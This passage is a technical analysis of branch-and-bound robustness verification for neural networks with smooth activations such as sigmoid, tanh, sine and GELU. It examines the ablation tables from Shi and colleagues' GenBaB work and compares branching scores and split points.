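The gain from a third piece depends heavily on the function. For tanh on −1 to 3, equal thirds are only slightly better than two halves. The sine bends more often, so it gains more. On −2.5 to 3, an interval Shi and colleagues use as an illustration, two halves leave 4.21, the best single cut, near 1.65, leaves about 3.2, and equal thirds leave 1.52.

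Shi and colleagues compared K = 2 with K = 3 on CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 problems for each network. Over four sigmoid networks, the two settings verified 185 and 184 problems. On the sine networks, three pieces were clearly better:

| Sine network | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 100 | 54 | 63 |
| 4 layers of 200 | 34 | 39 |
| 4 layers of 500 | 20 | 25 |

The main experiment in the same paper also uses K = 3 and gives 64, 37 and 25, so differences of one or two problems are probably noise. The gains of five to nine are larger.

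The published version, which uses two pieces and optimised points, verified 60, 35 and 22 problems on these networks, or 117 in total, compared with 108 for two equal pieces and 127 for three. Other details changed between the versions, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that for a function that bends as often as the sine, adding a third piece helps more than optimising the cut between two. Neither version combines three pieces with optimised points. The balance condition would extend directly to three pieces, with curvature times width squared equal in all of them, and a table for one-input functions would only need to store two points per interval instead of one.

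## What the experiments show about each choice

The relaxation gap suggests that an optimised branching point should help GELU a great deal and tanh very little. Shi and colleagues tested this in an ablation, which adds the parts of a method one at a time. The ablation also tested their BBPS score, which estimates the bound after a split by taking a shortcut to the input. No other published experiment seems to vary the score and the point separately on the same smooth networks, so most of the direct evidence about either choice comes from this ablation.

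### Twelve networks, 300 seconds per problem

Shi and colleagues trained 12 fully connected classifiers on CIFAR-10, with four or six layers of 100 to 500 neurons. Four use sigmoid, two tanh, three sine and three GELU. They trained each network on images altered by seven gradient steps designed to fool it. Networks trained on unaltered images usually misclassify images after tiny changes, which leaves a verifier little to prove. The perturbation limit ε is 1/255 per pixel, one step on the usual brightness scale.

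They removed every image that bound propagation with untuned lines could already prove, and every image for which a gradient attack found a counterexample. They then kept the first 100 remaining images for each network. Bound propagation with untuned lines therefore proves none of them, and the counts below describe only hard problems. The time limit was 300 seconds per problem on one GTX 1080 Ti.

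The table gives the total number of verified problems for each activation. All four versions tune their lines. The second version uses the extended BaBSR score, which compares only the constants in the bound.

| Activation | Networks | No splits | BaBSR, midpoint | BBPS, midpoint | BBPS, optimised point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 | 126 | 138 | 193 | 196 |
| Tanh | 2 | 31 | 42 | 58 | 59 |
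| Sine | 3 | 10 | 24 | 111 | 117 |
| GELU | 3 | 104 | 157 | 169 | 186 |
| All | 12 | 271 | 361 | 531 | 558 |

Splitting with BaBSR proved 90 problems that tuned lines alone could not. Switching to BBPS added 170 more, and the optimised points added 27.

### Sigmoid, tanh and sine: the score does nearly all the work

On the sigmoid networks, splitting with the weaker score, BaBSR, proved only 12 more problems than no splitting, while BBPS proved 55 more than BaBSR. On the sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, 28 problems were proved without splits, 34 with BaBSR and 57 with BBPS. On the sine network of the same size, the counts were 4, 9 and 56.

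BBPS takes more computation per split than BaBSR, so these gains must come from better choices of neuron.

With optimised split points, the verifier solved three more problems on the four sigmoid networks and one more on the two tanh networks. None of these networks gained more than one. The small gains are consistent with the midpoint usually being close to the best split point for tanh. A difference of one problem also means little on its own, because repeated counts for the same setting have differed by up to two.

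Even so, the optimised points raised the number of problems solved on ten of the 12 networks and lowered it on none, though six of the ten gains were only one problem each. Their advantage on S-shaped curves is probably real but too small to matter much in practice.

The results for sine are harder to explain. On an interval from −2 to 3, the optimised point removes far more of the gap than the midpoint does, yet using it solved only six more problems across the three sine networks. Many of the intervals may contain several bends, which no single cut can separate. The larger gains from cutting sine intervals into three pieces are consistent with this explanation.

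### GELU: the point adds more than the score

The pattern reverses for GELU. GenBaB solved 82 more GELU problems than tuned lines alone. Splitting at the midpoint with the simple score accounted for 53 of these, BBPS for 12 and the optimised split points for 17.

| GELU network | No splits | BaBSR, midpoint | BBPS, midpoint | BBPS, optimised point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 100 | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |
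| 4 layers of 200 | 33 | 54 | 59 | 65 |
| 4 layers of 500 | 27 | 39 | 36 | 39 |

BaBSR probably does better here because it was designed for ReLU, which GELU resembles. On the interval from −1 to 4, GELU's upper line has an intercept of 0.67 and lies at most 0.74 above the curve. The intercept, which BaBSR keeps, is therefore a fair measure of the error, unlike on a tanh interval far from zero.

The gain from the points is also what the geometry predicts, because the midpoint of a lopsided interval misses GELU's corner.

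On the widest network, which is also the largest of the three GELU networks, BBPS with midpoints solved 36 problems and BaBSR solved 39. Optimised points raised BBPS to 39, so the complete method only matched the simple baseline. The three-problem difference with midpoints is small and could be luck, but this is the only one of the 12 networks where BBPS, the better-founded score, did worse than BaBSR.

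### The combination that is missing

Two scores and two point rules make four combinations, and Shi and colleagues ran three. They never tried BaBSR with optimised points.

The two choices interact because BBPS needs the branching point to score a neuron. Loading the table therefore changes both which neuron BBPS picks and where the verifier splits it. The ablation cannot separate these two effects in the 17 extra GELU problems.

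The omission is probably harmless for sigmoid and tanh, because the optimised points change so little. It could matter for GELU, because if most of the benefit comes from splitting near the corner, BaBSR with optimised points might match the full method on the two smaller networks and beat it on the largest.

### Networks trained for ordinary accuracy

The other experiments compare the full GenBaB method with no splitting, so they measure only the combined effect of both choices. For MNIST, Shi and colleagues used networks from earlier work and the first 100 test images, without filtering out the easy ones.

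| MNIST network | No splits | GenBaB | Most that attacks allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 100 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 200 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 layers of 100 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, ConvSmall | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 200 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 layers of 100 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, ConvSmall | 69 | 75 | 98 |

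GenBaB proved additional images robust on six of the eight networks. It proved no more on the nine-layer sigmoid network, where up to 30 more images may be robust, or on the tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds on the remaining images that are too loose for splitting to fix, possibly because the networks weren't trained for robustness.

Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose every split raises the bound of both halves by 0.1. Raising a bound of −0.45 above zero then takes five levels of splits, or 31 splits in all. A bound of −2.95 takes 30 levels, or about a billion splits. No available choice of neuron or split point would make that feasible, so on such problems the verifier needs better bounds first.

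### Larger perturbations and a convolutional network

Shi and colleagues also tried larger perturbations on networks with four layers of 100 neurons. Each cell gives the count without splits, then the count with GenBaB.

| Activation | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 33 → 56 | 16 → 37 |
| Tanh | 15 → 26 | 11 → 19 |
| Sine | 11 → 65 | 2 → 22 |
| GELU | 39 → 65 | 34 → 35 |

The sine network's count is higher at 2/255 than at 1/255, where it is 60, presumably because the filter keeps a different set of images at each perturbation size. Differences between these columns therefore can't be read as a decline in performance as the perturbation grows.

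In the last GELU entry, the full method proved only one extra problem at 8/255. This is odd because larger perturbations widen the pre-activation intervals, and an optimised point should help GELU most when those intervals are wide. The bounds may be too loose at 8/255, as on the MNIST networks, or few of the remaining images may be robust. An ablation at this perturbation would have been the most demanding test of the branching points, but Shi and colleagues ran theirs only at 1/255.

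GenBaB did much better on a GELU ResNet, a convolutional network with blocks that can pass their input forward unchanged. This one has two such blocks and six convolutional and fully connected layers. Shi and colleagues trained it against perturbations of 2/255, and the number of verified instances rose from 24 without splits to 74 with them. This is their strongest sign that splitting smooth neurons works beyond plain fully connected networks, though it does not show whether the gain comes from the score used to choose neurons or from the choice of split points.

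### Networks that mix ReLU with other functions

Some of the largest gains from splitting were on vision transformers. The four that Shi and colleagues trained contain ReLU, products, quotients, squares, square roots and exponentials. Attacks found no counterexample for 300 problems across the four. Of these, alpha-beta-CROWN verified 22 without splits, and GenBaB verified 242.

Most of that gain is unrelated to smooth functions. The table separates this part from the rest, and both columns with splits use BBPS as the score.

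| Model | No splits | ReLU splits only | Splits on all functions | Most that attacks allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power plant planning | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

Splitting only the ReLU neurons accounted for 213 of the 220 extra transformer problems solved. Splitting everything else as well added one or two on each of the four networks. This gain is small and a poor basis for judging how well GenBaB handles smooth functions.

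The last row is the benchmark whose constraints involve sine, sigmoid and products. On this benchmark, replacing filtered smart branching with BBPS as the ReLU score solved three more problems, and then splitting the other functions as well as ReLU solved one more.

LSTMs contain no ReLU, so any gain there comes from splitting sigmoid, tanh and products. The gains were modest. On an MNIST network that reads each image in seven slices, the number of verified images rose from 82 to 84, where the upper bound from attacks is 98. On two CIFAR-10 networks it rose from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, out of 100 each. This may be partly because splitting a product removes a smaller share of the gap than splitting a narrow piece of a curve.

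Shi and colleagues also ran GenBaB on three attention networks from Wei and colleagues, whose own verifier has specialised bounds for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Out of 500 MNIST images per network, the specialised verifier verified 406, 358 and 206. Alpha-beta-CROWN verified 444, 388 and 176 without splits, and 450, 455 and 232 with them. On the largest network, the specialised bounds did better than the general ones without splits, but worse than the general ones with splits.

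### Rules that nobody has run side by side

The ablation compares only two branching points, the midpoint and the one from the table. It does not include zero, the inflection point, the output midpoint or a point taken from the relaxed solution. For GELU, the most serious omission is zero, which is close to the optimised point on many intervals. A verifier that splits at zero might solve most of the 17 extra problems without the table.

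Lin and Hong (2026) split neurons at zero on some networks and at the smallest-area point on others, but never tried both on the same network, so their recovery counts cannot show whether the smallest-area rule was worth its extra computation.

There is even less evidence for splitting at a point taken from the relaxed solution. Wu and colleagues refine sigmoids at the value in a spurious counterexample, but Shi and colleagues did not run that method on the CIFAR-10 networks because they had not obtained the code. The ReLU score of Li and colleagues does benefit from using the input where the proof fails, but it only helps choose which neuron to split, since a ReLU neuron offers no choice of split point.

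The evidence on scores has a similar gap. BBPS outperformed an extended BaBSR that Shi and colleagues built, but BaBSR's constants suit sigmoid and tanh poorly. A score that weights the distance between a neuron's bounding lines by its influence, as VeriNet's error matrix does, would have been a stronger baseline. Shi and colleagues could not run VeriNet on the CIFAR-10 networks or the two convolutional MNIST networks, because at that size it needs a licence for a commercial solver, and the vendor refused them an academic one.

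Albool and Shoukry have since used a score of this kind in BernBRS, their program for networks with polynomial activations. A neuron's score is its share of the remaining error times three quarters, the fraction that a split in the middle should remove. An input's score is the total error that halving its range should remove across all neurons. If an input accounts for half the width of a neuron's interval, halving the input's range removes 1 − 0.75², or about 44 percent, of that neuron's error. If it accounts for a hundredth, halving removes about 1 percent. The program splits the neuron or input with the highest score. The same formula could rank tanh and GELU neurons, with a measured fraction in place of the three quarters, but nobody seems to have compared it with BBPS.

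### How far the counts depend on time and on the lines

The number of verified problems also depends on the time limit, and Shi and colleagues plot one against the other. Without splits the verifier soon runs out of work, while the versions that split keep proving more problems as the limit rises. The 300-second counts are one point on those curves, measured on a graphics card from 2017. A faster card would act like a longer limit, but the gain would be modest because a full tree doubles in size with each level, so ten times the computation adds only about three more levels.

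The lines matter too. Kern and colleagues verified more problems with their tunable lines than alpha-CROWN, the tuned bound propagation inside alpha-beta-CROWN, even for GELU, for which alpha-CROWN has specially designed lines. Better lines would prove some of the ablation's problems before any split, and they could change which neurons are worth splitting in the rest. The same applies to intervals. Zhou and colleagues gained two percentage points on vision transformers with tighter intervals, about as much as Shi and colleagues gained on theirs by splitting the non-ReLU functions.

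Competition results can't settle the matter either, because they compare whole programs. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which includes GenBaB, came first among the 13 tools that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, but it also uses tuned lines, cutting planes and, for smaller networks, an exact integer-programming solver.

The software nonetheless has defaults. According to MathWorks's documentation, MATLAB's interface to alpha-beta-CROWN uses the shortcut score by default for nonlinear functions and offers a BaBSR-like score as a faster but less accurate alternative. Each split produces two pieces unless the user asks for more. The interface ranks a split by its worse half by default. The documentation adds that ranking by the better half "can work better on some models", but doesn't specify which ones.
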